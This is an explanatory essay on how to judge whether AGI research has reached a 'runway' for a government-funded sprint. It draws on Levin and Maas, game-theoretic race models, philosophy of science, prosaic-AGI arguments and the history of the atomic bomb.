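# How to tell when the theory needed for AGI is ready for an engineering project

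## What is a runway to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across the whole range of cognitive tasks. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas used the term "runway" for the stage at which AGI is close enough that a government could reach it quickly by spending an enormous amount of money. They asked how anyone could tell that this stage had begun, which is a narrower question than the one forecasters usually ask, when AGI will arrive. Levin, who worked in politics and international studies at Cambridge, and Maas, who worked in international law and governance at Copenhagen, were worried about how states would behave once they believed AGI was that close.

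The model case is the atomic bomb. If the United States had spent 4% or even 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no working bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature. Nobody had yet broken the task into pieces such as uranium enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses (charges shaped to focus a blast inward), so nobody could have known where to spend the money. By 1942 physicists had a far clearer roadmap, and the government could set engineers to work on its parts.

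A runway to AGI would be the counterpart of 1942 in the development of the atomic bomb. Researchers would have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and formulated the remaining questions well enough for a massively funded engineering project to finish the job within years. The theory would not have to be complete. Levin and Maas allow that theoretical problems would remain on the runway, but a large body of well-paid computer scientists could confidently expect to solve them. Before the runway, it is unclear whether some of the problems can be solved at all.

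### The size of a sprint

Levin and Maas call the project that goes down the runway a sprint, and they base its scale on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Their comparison uses a figure from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report by the research service of the US Congress. Stine calculated that each programme took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, which is roughly $80 billion a year when scaled to the 2020 economy. The big scientific projects that Levin and Maas also use for comparison cost far less.

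| Project | Approximate cost per year | Length |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory | under $33 million | 19 years |
| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 13 years |
| Large Hadron Collider (construction) | $475 million | 10 years |
| ITER fusion reactor (projected) | just under $2 billion | 12 years |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 10 years |
| AGI sprint at 0.4% of US GDP | $80 billion | 3.5 to 8 years |

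Some of these projects arguably rival the atomic bomb or the moon landing as engineering, but they lacked the strategic urgency that Levin and Maas think leads governments to fund such work. They point out that the United States expected to spend about $16 billion a year on the F-35, a fighter aircraft that improves incrementally on its predecessors.

They define a sprint only loosely, as a project with very roughly one to two orders of magnitude more resources than existing ones. They think only a few rich states, and no private companies, could supply that much. That was a reasonable view in 2020, when by their count five major technology companies had research budgets of more than $10 billion a year and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million in computing to train. The time limit is also loose. Work that would otherwise take more than a decade should take a sprint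 about three and a half years, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with Apollo. Those spans fit the dates that Stine gives: Roosevelt tentatively approved the bomb in January 1942 and the first test came in July 1945, while Congress funded Apollo in 1961 and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969.

A sprint does not need a secret site like Los Alamos. A government could covertly back private firms, and computing work can be spread over many sites. Of the Manhattan Project's features, Levin and Maas treat only massive funding and strategic urgency as essential. Stine's comparison of Apollo with American energy research suggests adding a concrete goal to that list. Energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s cost more in total than Apollo, $118 billion against $98 billion in 2008 dollars, but observers generally consider it less successful. The money was spent more slowly, over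 35 years, and on several goals that sometimes conflicted.

### Surface area

Levin and Maas explain why money helps at one stage and not at another with a metaphor from the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's handbook for small groups that study how to make AI safe. A solid iron cube one metre on each side weighs about 16,000 pounds. An average person can lift about 100 pounds, so about 150 people should be able to move the cube, but only about ten can fit around it, which is too few to lift it.

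The surface area of a research problem is the extent to which people and money can contribute to it at the same time. A problem with little surface area may need a chain of abstract insights from the best minds in a field, and hiring more PhDs does not speed this up because each insight depends on the one before. When the surface area is large, separate teams can work on well-defined sub-problems at once, and a sponsor can "buy progress". On this account, the runway begins when theory has expanded the surface area so much that funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project would bring success within several years.

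Levin and Maas imagine a continuum. At one end, before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, nobody had yet conceived of the field, and extra funding would have done almost nothing. At the other end, every scientific question has an answer and all that remains is to build a certain machine, feed it data or reassign enough existing computers. They concede that nobody can precisely measure where we are between these ends. They have also changed the metaphor somewhat from MIRI's version. MIRI hoped to enlarge the surface by getting more people to think independently about the problem, whereas Levin and Maas expect advances in theory to enlarge it, after which the extra people become useful. If MIRI's version is right, early funding for many independent thinkers could itself help create a runway.

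### Three possibilities

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought it most likely that research had not yet reached the runway. In their view, the impressive results of the 2010s did not mean that larger versions of the same techniques would reach general intelligence. Researchers might not yet have discovered some basic ingredient of human thought, or they might misunderstand some essential aspect of intelligence. Decades of steady work could still solve such problems, but nobody yet had a plan that engineers could follow.

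Alternatively, the field may already have been on the runway, with few people noticing. This would be the case if GPT-3 fell short of human performance mainly because it was too small, and orders of magnitude more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), data and computing would close the gap. In that case, states could have overtaken OpenAI by outspending it, and either they had missed the chance or one of them had secretly begun.

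The remaining possibility is that no runway ever appears. Progress continues at its ordinary pace, with no clear roadmap, until a keystone breakthrough: a single late discovery in mathematics, neuroscience or computer science that makes AGI immediately possible with existing machines and methods. Spending $80 billion a year would not have helped much at any stage. Nobody could know in advance that AGI would arrive this way, since the only proof would be its sudden appearance.

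Their case against the keystone is that all the closest precedents, from the atomic bomb to the Large Hadron Collider, needed large-scale engineering. This argument is weaker than it looks because they drew the precedents from famous megaprojects, which excludes any technology that became easy to build after one cheap discovery. The precedents show that some goals have runways, but not how often difficult goals do.

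They inferred that the runway was still in the future from how laboratories and researchers were behaving. Almost no leading laboratory or researcher described AGI as fully theorised, no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and there were no credible rumours of a secret American or Chinese programme. People with much to gain were acting as though the runway had not arrived. This counts as evidence, but it is evidence about what those people believed, and it holds only while they keep acting that way.

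### Six signals

To improve on such inferences, Levin and Maas proposed six classes of signal that the surface area had grown large enough:

- Roadmapped sub-problems: researchers can list a set of separate problems whose solutions would together amount to AGI.
- Production function: they can estimate from data how much capability a given amount of computing, data or training time will yield.
- Capital intensiveness: progress depends more on things that money reliably buys, such as hardware, than on unpredictable human insight.
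- Parallelism: several approaches to each likely bottleneck are available at once, so that one failure does not stop the project.
- Feedback speed: teams can test an idea and learn the result quickly, without long training in the physical world.
- Behaviour of key actors: laboratories, investors or governments act as if they knew how to use vastly larger sums.

Levin and Maas explain that the descriptions have to be vague, because criteria concrete enough to apply directly would already reveal how near the runway is. They meant the list as the start of a research programme. The list mixes direct evidence about the state of the research with indirect evidence from the behaviour of key actors, who may have private information but may also be wrong.

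### Dates, milestones and intelligence explosions

A runway is different from a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Levin and Maas cite surveys in which a large proportion of AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at many or all tasks within four or five decades. Such a forecast combines theory, money and politics into one date. Suppose two researchers both say 2050, one because ideas are missing and the other because nobody will pay for a project that could start tomorrow. They agree on the date, but only the second believes that the field is on a runway.

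A capability milestone is also different from a runway, because it shows what a system can do, not whether a great deal of money could now solve the problems that remain. Levin and Maas considered GPT-3 perhaps the most startling AI advance of the preceding year, yet it was consistent with all three of their possibilities. It might have needed only more parameters, it might have lacked an undiscovered ingredient, or it might have had latent abilities that one inexpensive technique would later release.

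An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AGI designs a better successor, which designs a better one still, until the result greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. Levin and Maas place this after AGI, as part of what would make AGI so valuable to a state. The runway comes before AGI, and governments choose to fund a sprint down it.

### Why states might start racing

Levin and Maas judged that the incentives to cooperate on AI were fairly good in 2020. A state that joined international efforts won favourable publicity and faced less competition. A state that didn't cooperate gained only modest short-term advantages, such as better tools for cyberwarfare, and the much larger benefits of AGI were distant and uncertain. Levin and Maas warn that this situation could be misleading, because it may last only while governments keep concluding that no amount of money would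 let them sprint to AGI.

Once a government believes it has a runway to AGI, it will also reason that its rival has one. It may then start a sprint first as a precaution, even if it is unsure that the science is ready and never wanted AGI for conquest. Levin and Maas think that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrongly judged that the runway had arrived when it spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. A premature sprint can set off a race just as well as a timely one.

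Levin and Maas call this a one-off prisoner's dilemma but don't state the payoffs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked them out at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, and it receives A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries lose c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

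Purely for illustration, let A be 100, B 20, x 0.2 and c 10. A country's expected payoffs are then these:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 60 | 26 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 |

If the rival keeps to baseline, accelerating raises the country's payoff from 60 to 74, because the better odds of being first add 24 and the added danger subtracts only 10. If the rival accelerates, the danger is present whatever the country does, so accelerating only improves its odds of being first, which raises its payoff from 26 to 50. The country therefore does better by accelerating in both cases. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both accelerate and each gets 50, when each would have gotten 60 if both had kept to baseline.

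The trap exists only while (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, meaning that the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared cost. If c rises to 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 54, which is less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint. Each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to, but if it expected restraint, its best reply would now be restraint too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the difficulty is that each country must trust the other to show restraint.

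Abraham and colleagues then let the game run over many rounds, and here the nearness of AGI enters. Call p the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Until it arrives, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI in each round: C apiece if both keep to baseline, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each commits to one pace for the whole game, mutual restraint is stable when

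((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the original numbers, the second bracket equals 14. When AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds if its ordinary returns exceed those of accelerating alone by more than 0.14 a round. At a 30% chance, the margin has to be more than 6. The players' intentions are the same in both cases, and only the closeness of AGI differs. Levin and Maas feared this shift, but Abraham and colleagues hold p constant within a game, so they compare a distant AGI with a near one without modelling the change from one to the other.

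Countries that can monitor each other and change course can also threaten to speed up permanently if the other side cheats. This threat becomes less effective as AGI approaches, because AGI's arrival ends the race and may leave no later chance to punish cheating.

The same inequality limits Levin and Maas's argument. If c is larger than the expected gain from accelerating alone, the bracket is negative, and bringing AGI nearer makes restraint easier to sustain. On this model, reaching the runway pushes states towards a race only if they think the gain from accelerating alone outweighs the danger.

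### What the first to arrive would gain

Levin and Maas write that AGI could give the first state to have it geopolitical dominance, partly because it might soon lead to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give a state a decisive military advantage. The leap in military power would have to be extremely fast, or rivals would keep up with projects of their own, and it would have to destroy a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. They find the assumption of a decisive advantage less secure for AGI itself, because a state's advantage might come from spreading AGI through its economy and depend little on being first. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025),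 a collection of commissioned papers, covers a related dispute over whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If it mainly spreads them, A and B are closer together and states have less incentive to race.

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the winner of a race to AGI would gain a decisive advantage, and argue that this is a reason not to race. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. The risk of losing control of the system is also, in theory, highest when capability grows suddenly, which is what would make the advantage decisive. And the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Taking these risks into account, they give each state a payoff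 of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine.

The conclusion depends on the 10, which is an assumption. The game has the same structure as the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues reach when c is large, so the two analyses differ less in their logic than in their assumptions about how governments would weigh the danger. Mistrust could still start a race. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. Because the United States regards Chinese dominance as at least as bad as losing control, it builds. The two countries could also settle into sabotaging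 each other, as they do in the simplest model in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, even though cooperation would bring them the most growth. Conditions for cooperation may emerge in Root's work only after he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

Levin and Maas expect the change to be abrupt if the runway depends on a few theoretical breakthroughs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also makes the comparison with the bomb in *Situational Awareness*, part *IV. The Project*, where he recalls that the US government launched the Manhattan Project after most scientists had come to think a bomb was near. But he expects the consensus on AGI to form gradually, as actual results bear out the extrapolations. Outsiders would then have some time to watch opinion shift, whereas if a breakthrough opens the runway overnight,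 they would need to have their measures ready beforehand.

Levin and Maas want such measures because a hurried sprint could compromise safety, and because democracies might overlook the signs while an authoritarian state sprinted in secret. They recognise that publishing a test for the runway could be dangerous, since every government might learn from it at once that a sprint was worth trying. But they think it would be worse to leave governments trying to work this out in private. They are most likely to be right if governments fear the dangers of AGI more than they want its benefits, because a public signal would then give them some of the common knowledge that Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for an agreement. If governments want the benefits more, they would treat the same signal as a reason to hurry.

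## When is a theory mature enough to build from?

Levin and Maas say that a field reaches the runway once it has made its key theoretical breakthroughs, but they do not say how complete a theory must be before engineers can work from it. Böhme, van den Daele and Krohn took up a similar question in *Die Finalisierung der Wissenschaft* ("The Finalization of Science", 1973). They argued that outside goals can steer a science once its basic theory is complete, and they called this change finalization, from the Latin *finis*, a goal.

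### Finished theories and outside goals

The thesis divides the life of a science into three phases. At first no theory is strong enough to organise the field, as in mechanics before Newton or genetics before the double helix, and researchers try out all kinds of problems. Then a research programme becomes established, and its theory largely determines which problem comes next. Once the fundamental theory is complete, researchers can use it to tackle many new problems, but the theory gives them no reason to prefer one over another. They can then choose according to economic, social or political goals. Böhme and colleagues called this state "theoretical maturity" and gave physics and chemistry as examples.

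The Starnberg group distinguished finalization, in which outside goals guide the development of new theory, from the ordinary application of known results. In agricultural chemistry, for example, chemists extended their theory to soils and plants because farmers wanted better harvests. This is one of the case studies in *Finalization in Science* (Schäfer, 1983), a collection of the group's work in English.

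The argument depends on the idea of a closed theory, one that scientists can no longer improve with small changes and can only replace as a whole. The group took this idea from the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who held that the laws of a closed theory will be correct at all times, wherever its concepts fit experience. The economist Manfred Tietzel attacked the group's use of the idea in 1978. *Die Finalisierungsthese der Starnberger Wissenschaftsphilosophen* (Seng, 2014), a seminar presentation on the dispute, reports his argument that a theory's past successes cannot guarantee its future ones, and that the group had relied on Heisenberg's reputation where it needed an independent test. In the early 1980s, philosophical critics were still making a related complaint that the group had never established that completed theories exist in any sense that would support the thesis.

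This criticism matters less for an engineering project than it seems to. Newtonian mechanics turned out to be incomplete, but it was accurate enough to take astronauts to the Moon. Engineers need a theory that holds over the range of conditions they will work in, even if it is later replaced. But if a theory only has to be good enough for the job, somebody has to say what the job requires, and the thesis offers no way to measure that.

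Completeness may not be enough either. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid with internal friction moves, had reached their modern form by 1845. They have no known general solution. Mathematicians could simplify them by ignoring friction, but the simplified equations falsely imply that a body moving steadily through a fluid meets no resistance. Heidelberger's *Models in Fluid Dynamics* describes how engineers relied on rules of thumb and experiments until 1904, when Ludwig Prandtl split the problem in two. He confined the effects of friction to a thin layer next to the body's surface and treated the flow outside it as frictionless. Both parts were then simple enough to calculate approximately. He used the method to work out the drag on a flat plate, and his student Heinrich Blasius extended it to cylinders in 1907.

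Heidelberger argues that Prandtl needed a new physical idea to arrive at this layer, not just deduction from the equations, and that applying a theory to an engineering problem often takes creative work of this kind. The fundamental theory was available 59 years before the most useful engineering calculations were. Even then, engineers outside Germany were slow to adopt the method, and it was fully accepted only after the Second World War. Someone who judged the theory ready for engineering once the equations existed would have been half a century too early.

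The finalization thesis is consistent with this case, because its supporters expected specialised theories to need approximations justified by a practical purpose. But the case shows that being able to steer research towards outside goals is little evidence that the research will finish within years. A government can direct a mature science towards a goal and still wait decades for someone like Prandtl to find the right approximation.

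### Is the field ripe?

Alvin Weinberg, who directed the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, approached the question as someone who had to divide up money. His *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964, first published in *Minerva* in 1963) starts from the observation that science will eventually require more than society can give it, so governments will have to choose between fields. He separated internal criteria from external ones, such as a field's value to technology, society and neighbouring sciences. The two internal criteria, as restated in Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*, are whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are really competent.

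Weinberg thought molecular biology passed very well. However, he gave no procedure for measuring readiness, and in practice panels of specialists decided. He recognized that the people best able to judge whether a field is ready are usually the people who will receive the money, which gives them a conflict of interest. An AI laboratory that says AGI needs only more funding has the same conflict, and so does a theorist who says it needs more theory.

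Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed a more detailed test in *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008). They wanted to know why research and development solves some social problems and does little about others. Their first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution. The second is that people must be able to assess its effects using relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria. The third is that research is most likely to be decisive when it improves an existing standardised technical core.

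Vaccines satisfy all three. A vaccine contains most of what is needed to prevent the disease, so it works in very different clinics and countries, even where the health system is poor. Doctors can count how many vaccinated people fall ill. Researchers developing a new vaccine start from the established method of exposing the immune system to something that resembles the disease but does less harm.

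Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccination with the teaching of reading. No teaching method contains the cause of learning the way a vaccine contains the cause of immunity, because the result depends on the teacher, the child, the school and the home. People disagree about what to measure and what the measurements mean. Teaching also has no standard core that research can improve year after year, so a method that succeeds in one school often disappoints in the next. Decades of educational research have therefore produced nothing like the steady gains of medicine.

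The third rule requires only a technical core, which a field can have without the complete theory that the finalization thesis requires. Edward Jenner vaccinated against smallpox in 1796, before anyone knew what a virus was or how immunity worked. From then on, the field had something to build on by Sarewitz and Nelson's standard, although it was still far from ready by the standard of theoretical maturity.

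Their rules concern social problems, so they fit AGI imperfectly, but they help show where people disagree. Someone who thinks large neural networks are already a standard core that reliably improves with more work will see AGI as more like a vaccine. If improvement depends on many local tricks that work for one kind of task and fail for another, AGI is more like reading. The rule about uncontroversial criteria is also hard to satisfy, because experts who agree about what a system did can still disagree about whether it amounts to general intelligence.

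### What a well-formulated problem needs

Levin and Maas also require that the remaining questions be well formulated. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, examined what this involves in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), which lists several conditions that a well-structured problem should meet. There is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between, the moves between states, and whatever it learns about the problem. If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's description of what each action does is accurate. All this takes only a practical amount of computation.

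Suppose the problem is to prove a given theorem in a formal system of logic. The starting state is a list of axioms, and the moves are the rules of inference, each of which adds a line that follows from earlier lines. The goal is a list that ends with the theorem. A simple program can check each line, so deciding whether an attempt has succeeded takes no judgment. The problem may still be extremely hard, because the number of possible lists grows very quickly with their length. Simon's condition about practicable computation therefore matters here. He accepted that it makes the boundary depend on the solver, since one machine may be able to find a proof that is out of practical reach for another.

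Now suppose the problem is to make a machine that understands. There is no agreed test for understanding. Alan Turing proposed replacing a similar question, whether machines can think, with whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, but people can accept that a machine has passed and still deny that it understands anything. Without a test, there is no definite goal state, so nobody can tell whether one half-built machine is closer to the goal than another. The possible moves include changing the training data, building a robot body, studying infants and revising the concept of understanding. Ten thousand people hired to work on this problem would not know how to divide it among themselves.

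Simon regarded most problems in the world as ill structured, and thought they acquire structure only as people prepare them for solution. His main example is an architect designing a house. The architect starts without a complete test for a good house, but divides the job into the floor plan, the structure, the heating and so on, until each part is definite enough to work on. The client's preferences become clearer along the way. Because the parts interact, decisions that make sense for each part can still produce a bad house.

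Researchers can give structure to "make a machine that understands" in the same way, by replacing it with something like "answer these thousand questions about unfamiliar stories as accurately as a careful reader". This problem has a test and can be approached in many ways, but it may be the wrong problem, since a machine could pass using a method that fails on the next thousand questions. Defining AGI by performance across the whole range of cognitive tasks avoids the dispute about understanding, but it leaves an open-ended list of tasks. A well-formulated problem therefore needs a stated goal, a test for success and at least one known approach. A well-formulated set of problems also needs a reason to believe that solving them all would produce what the sponsor wanted.

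### Explanation, regularity and recipe

People who say "the theory is done" can mean that researchers have an explanation, a regularity or a recipe. An explanation shows why something happens, as Prandtl's boundary layer theory does for drag. A regularity predicts results without explaining them, like a formula that engineers fit to measurements of the pressure needed to push water through pipes. A recipe is a procedure that produces the result, but the people who follow it may not be able to explain why it works or predict what would happen if they changed it.

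The first builders of steam engines knew much more about how to make an engine work than about why it worked. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water from a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. In the early 1770s John Smeaton tested a model engine systematically, changing one part at a time, and used the results to build engines about twice as efficient. By then James Watt had thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder could stay hot. Sadi Carnot didn't publish a general theory of how much work heat can do until 1824, and he still believed that heat was a fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave thermodynamics its modern form around 1850.

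People built, sold and greatly improved steam engines for more than a century before anyone developed thermodynamics, the science that explains them. But Newcomen's engine drew on some earlier science, since experimenters in the seventeenth century had shown that the atmosphere has weight and can drive a piston into a vacuum.

The explanation did make it possible to calculate how much engines could still improve. In its modern form, Carnot's result is that no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h is the temperature of the heat source and *T*c is the temperature at which the engine gives off waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16%. Newcomen's engines achieved less than 1%. The formula also shows that hotter steam raises the limit. Smeaton could tell that one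 engine was better than another, but he could not have known how far either was from the best possible.

The steam engine shows that engineers can build something without an explanation of how it works, but it doesn't show that they can do so on a government's schedule. Watt's idea came 53 years after Newcomen's engine.

### The case for needing no new theory

If AGI is like the steam engine, waiting for a theory of intelligence would be a mistake. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gave the best-known historical support for this view in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the possible result, "prosaic AGI", which people would build without discovering any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Sutton was giving advice about research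 methods, and Christiano was describing a possibility he thought safety researchers should prepare for, so neither presented a proof that no new theory is needed. But together their essays suggest an argument with five premises.

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human understanding. His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers tried to program in what people know about the task, which helped at first, but systems based on large-scale search or learning later overtook theirs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. The networks that transformed computer vision, for example, relied on their designers' assumption that an object is the same object wherever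 it appears in the picture.

Later evidence partly favours Sutton. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) found that a network with much less of this built-in structure could match or beat the older designs if it first trained on a large enough collection of images. But that network was a transformer, a design invented only three years earlier. Sutton's history gives good reason to expect that the winning ideas will be general ones that benefit from more computation, though it doesn't show that researchers already have all of them.

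The argument also depends on the known ingredients being sufficient. Christiano thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce the fast, intuitive part of human thought, that simple mechanisms such as memory and attention could supply much of the rest, and that some form of reinforcement learning could train the whole system. But a network may be able to represent an ability without being able to learn it. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, but not that training will find the right settings from a realistic amount of data. AI has advanced a long way since 2016, largely with the ingredients Christiano listed, which should raise confidence in his view. An ingredient could still be missing, though, because it might be needed only for the last few abilities. Sutton himself has said that today's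 language models lack something essential, the ability to learn continually from their own experience.

The next premise is that computing power will keep growing until there is enough of it. Sutton relied on the long fall in the cost of each unit of computation. If that fall continued indefinitely, any fixed amount would eventually become affordable. But a runway requires success within years, and nobody can say when enough computation will be affordable without knowing how much is needed. More computation also does not automatically provide more data for a system to learn from.

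There must also be something suitable to train for. Search and learning both improve a score, and Sutton's examples had good ones. A program wins or loses at chess, and a speech recogniser gets a word right or wrong. General competence has no such score, so developers train on substitutes: predicting human text, pleasing human judges or passing tests that a computer can mark. A system could excel at all of these and still be poor at work whose quality takes years to judge. Skills learned on tasks with clear scores may carry over to tasks without them. Whether they do is a factual question, and the argument for prosaic AGI requires them to carry over across a very wide range of tasks.

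Finally, the argument holds only if engineers can finish the job without an explanation. The steam engine is evidence that they can, but its engineers could learn from failures, building stronger boilers after earlier ones exploded. Christiano raised the possibility of prosaic AGI because he feared that people would build it without knowing how to make it do what they wanted, and that building it would not teach them how. Prosaic AGI may still be possible, but a method for producing capability may arrive before a method for controlling it. A sponsor whose goal includes control therefore has further to go than one who wants only capability.

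The weakest points are the claims that the known ingredients are sufficient and that what works on tasks with scores will also work on tasks without them. Both claims concern scales and tasks that nobody has tried yet, so historical examples can make them more or less likely but cannot prove them.

### Is a regularity enough for a project?

If the argument for prosaic AGI is right, the runway does not have to begin with a breakthrough in the theory of intelligence. Levin and Maas allow for this, since one of their three possibilities was that GPT-3 already needed little more than greater size. In place of an explanation of intelligence, the project would need a regularity that holds from present systems all the way to AGI. Recipes alone are not enough, because a sponsor about to spend $80 billion a year needs some idea of what the money will buy.

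Engineers have often built expensive things on this basis. In the 1870s William Froude towed scale models of ships through a tank to predict the resistance of full-size ships. He could not derive it from the equations of fluid motion, so he estimated the friction on the hull from tests on planks, scaled up the remaining resistance by a separate rule, and checked the method by towing a real warship, HMS *Greyhound*. Naval architects could then compare hulls before building them, although Prandtl did not explain the friction until three decades later.

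A regularity can also fail without warning outside the range in which engineers measured it. Water moving slowly through a smooth pipe two centimetres wide flows in orderly layers, and the pressure needed to drive it rises in proportion to its speed. An engineer who had only measured speeds up to ten centimetres a second would predict that one metre a second needs ten times as much pressure as ten centimetres a second. At the higher speed the flow is turbulent and needs about eighty times as much, which the engineer could not have learned from the slower measurements.

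The remedy does not have to be a full explanation. Osborne Reynolds found by experiment in 1883 that the change depends on a single quantity, the speed multiplied by the pipe's width and divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity (a measure of how strongly it resists flowing). Trouble begins at a value of about 2,000, which this pipe reaches at ten centimetres a second:

(0.1 × 0.02) / 0.000001 = 2,000.

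Reynolds had found a better regularity, which showed where the old one stopped holding. Engineers could use it to plan for turbulence, although they could not derive turbulence from first principles.

In AI, the closest counterpart to Froude's method is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error or performance from its computing power, data or size. Developers can test such a law on small models before they pay for a large one, and then check it at each larger size. Froude's tests predicted resistance, which was what shipbuilders wanted to know, but a formula that predicts how well a model guesses the next word does not by itself predict whether the model can run a laboratory or a company. To plan a sprint from it, a sponsor would also need to know how that error relates to performance across the whole range of cognitive tasks, and how low the error must be before the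 project can stop. If the sponsor knew both, the scaling law could support an engineering project without any explanation of intelligence. If either were missing, the sponsor could pay for a predictable improvement and still not know how far away AGI was.

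## Did past crash programmes start from finished theory?

Neither of the programmes that Levin and Maas take as models for a sprint began with a finished theory. The United States committed itself to making atomic bombs before anyone had shown that plutonium would explode, and to landing on the Moon before NASA had settled how to get there. Well-informed people with much the same evidence disagreed about whether each goal was practical.

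### Judging the bomb, 1938 to 1942

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the controlled production of nuclear energy as "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he was referring to what was possible with the means and knowledge of the time, and Niels Bohr, Isidor Rabi, Robert Millikan and Albert Einstein agreed with him. This was a fair judgement. When the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, he knew of no element that would sustain one.

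In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they named fission, and that each split released a great deal of energy. Edward Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that at the end of January 1939 nobody knew whether fission also released new neutrons. Without them there would be no chain reaction, but if each fission released two neutrons that split other nuclei in turn, ten steps would produce about a thousand fissions and twenty steps about a million.

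By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. By the spring, experiments in New York and Paris had shown that each fission released two or more neutrons on average.

Bohr then found a reason to doubt that a bomb would follow. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element with different masses. Bohr argued that slow neutrons were splitting only the rare uranium-235, about 0.7% of the total. The common uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons for a lump of natural uranium to explode, so a bomb-maker would have to extract the uranium-235. The isotopes are chemically almost identical, so Bohr thought in 1939 that existing methods could not separate them on the necessary scale. He was right about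 the physics but underestimated industry's ability to carry out the separation.

Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Britain, accepted Bohr's argument and asked in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* what would happen if someone did have pure uranium-235. They needed to know its critical mass, the smallest amount in which neutrons multiply faster than they escape through the surface. Nobody had measured how uranium-235 behaves when fast neutrons hit it. They inferred from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission, and they assumed a value for the fission cross-section, the effective target size of a nucleus. On that assumption, a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus. They calculated that the critical radius was 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and that a uranium sphere of that size would weigh only about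 600 grams.

The true critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. The estimate was very sensitive to the assumed cross-section, because the mass depends on the cube of the radius. If the cross-section is half as large, a neutron travels twice as far and the critical mass is eight times greater. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless describes the analysis as fundamentally sound. Frisch and Peierls had the mechanism right, and their error helped their case, because the estimated 600 grams seemed within reach of a separation plant. They thought about 100,000 tubes could produce 100 grams a day by thermal diffusion, which concentrates the lighter isotope near a hot surface. In a less technical memorandum, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, they admitted that nobody had yet applied such methods to uranium and that they could not reliably estimate the cost.

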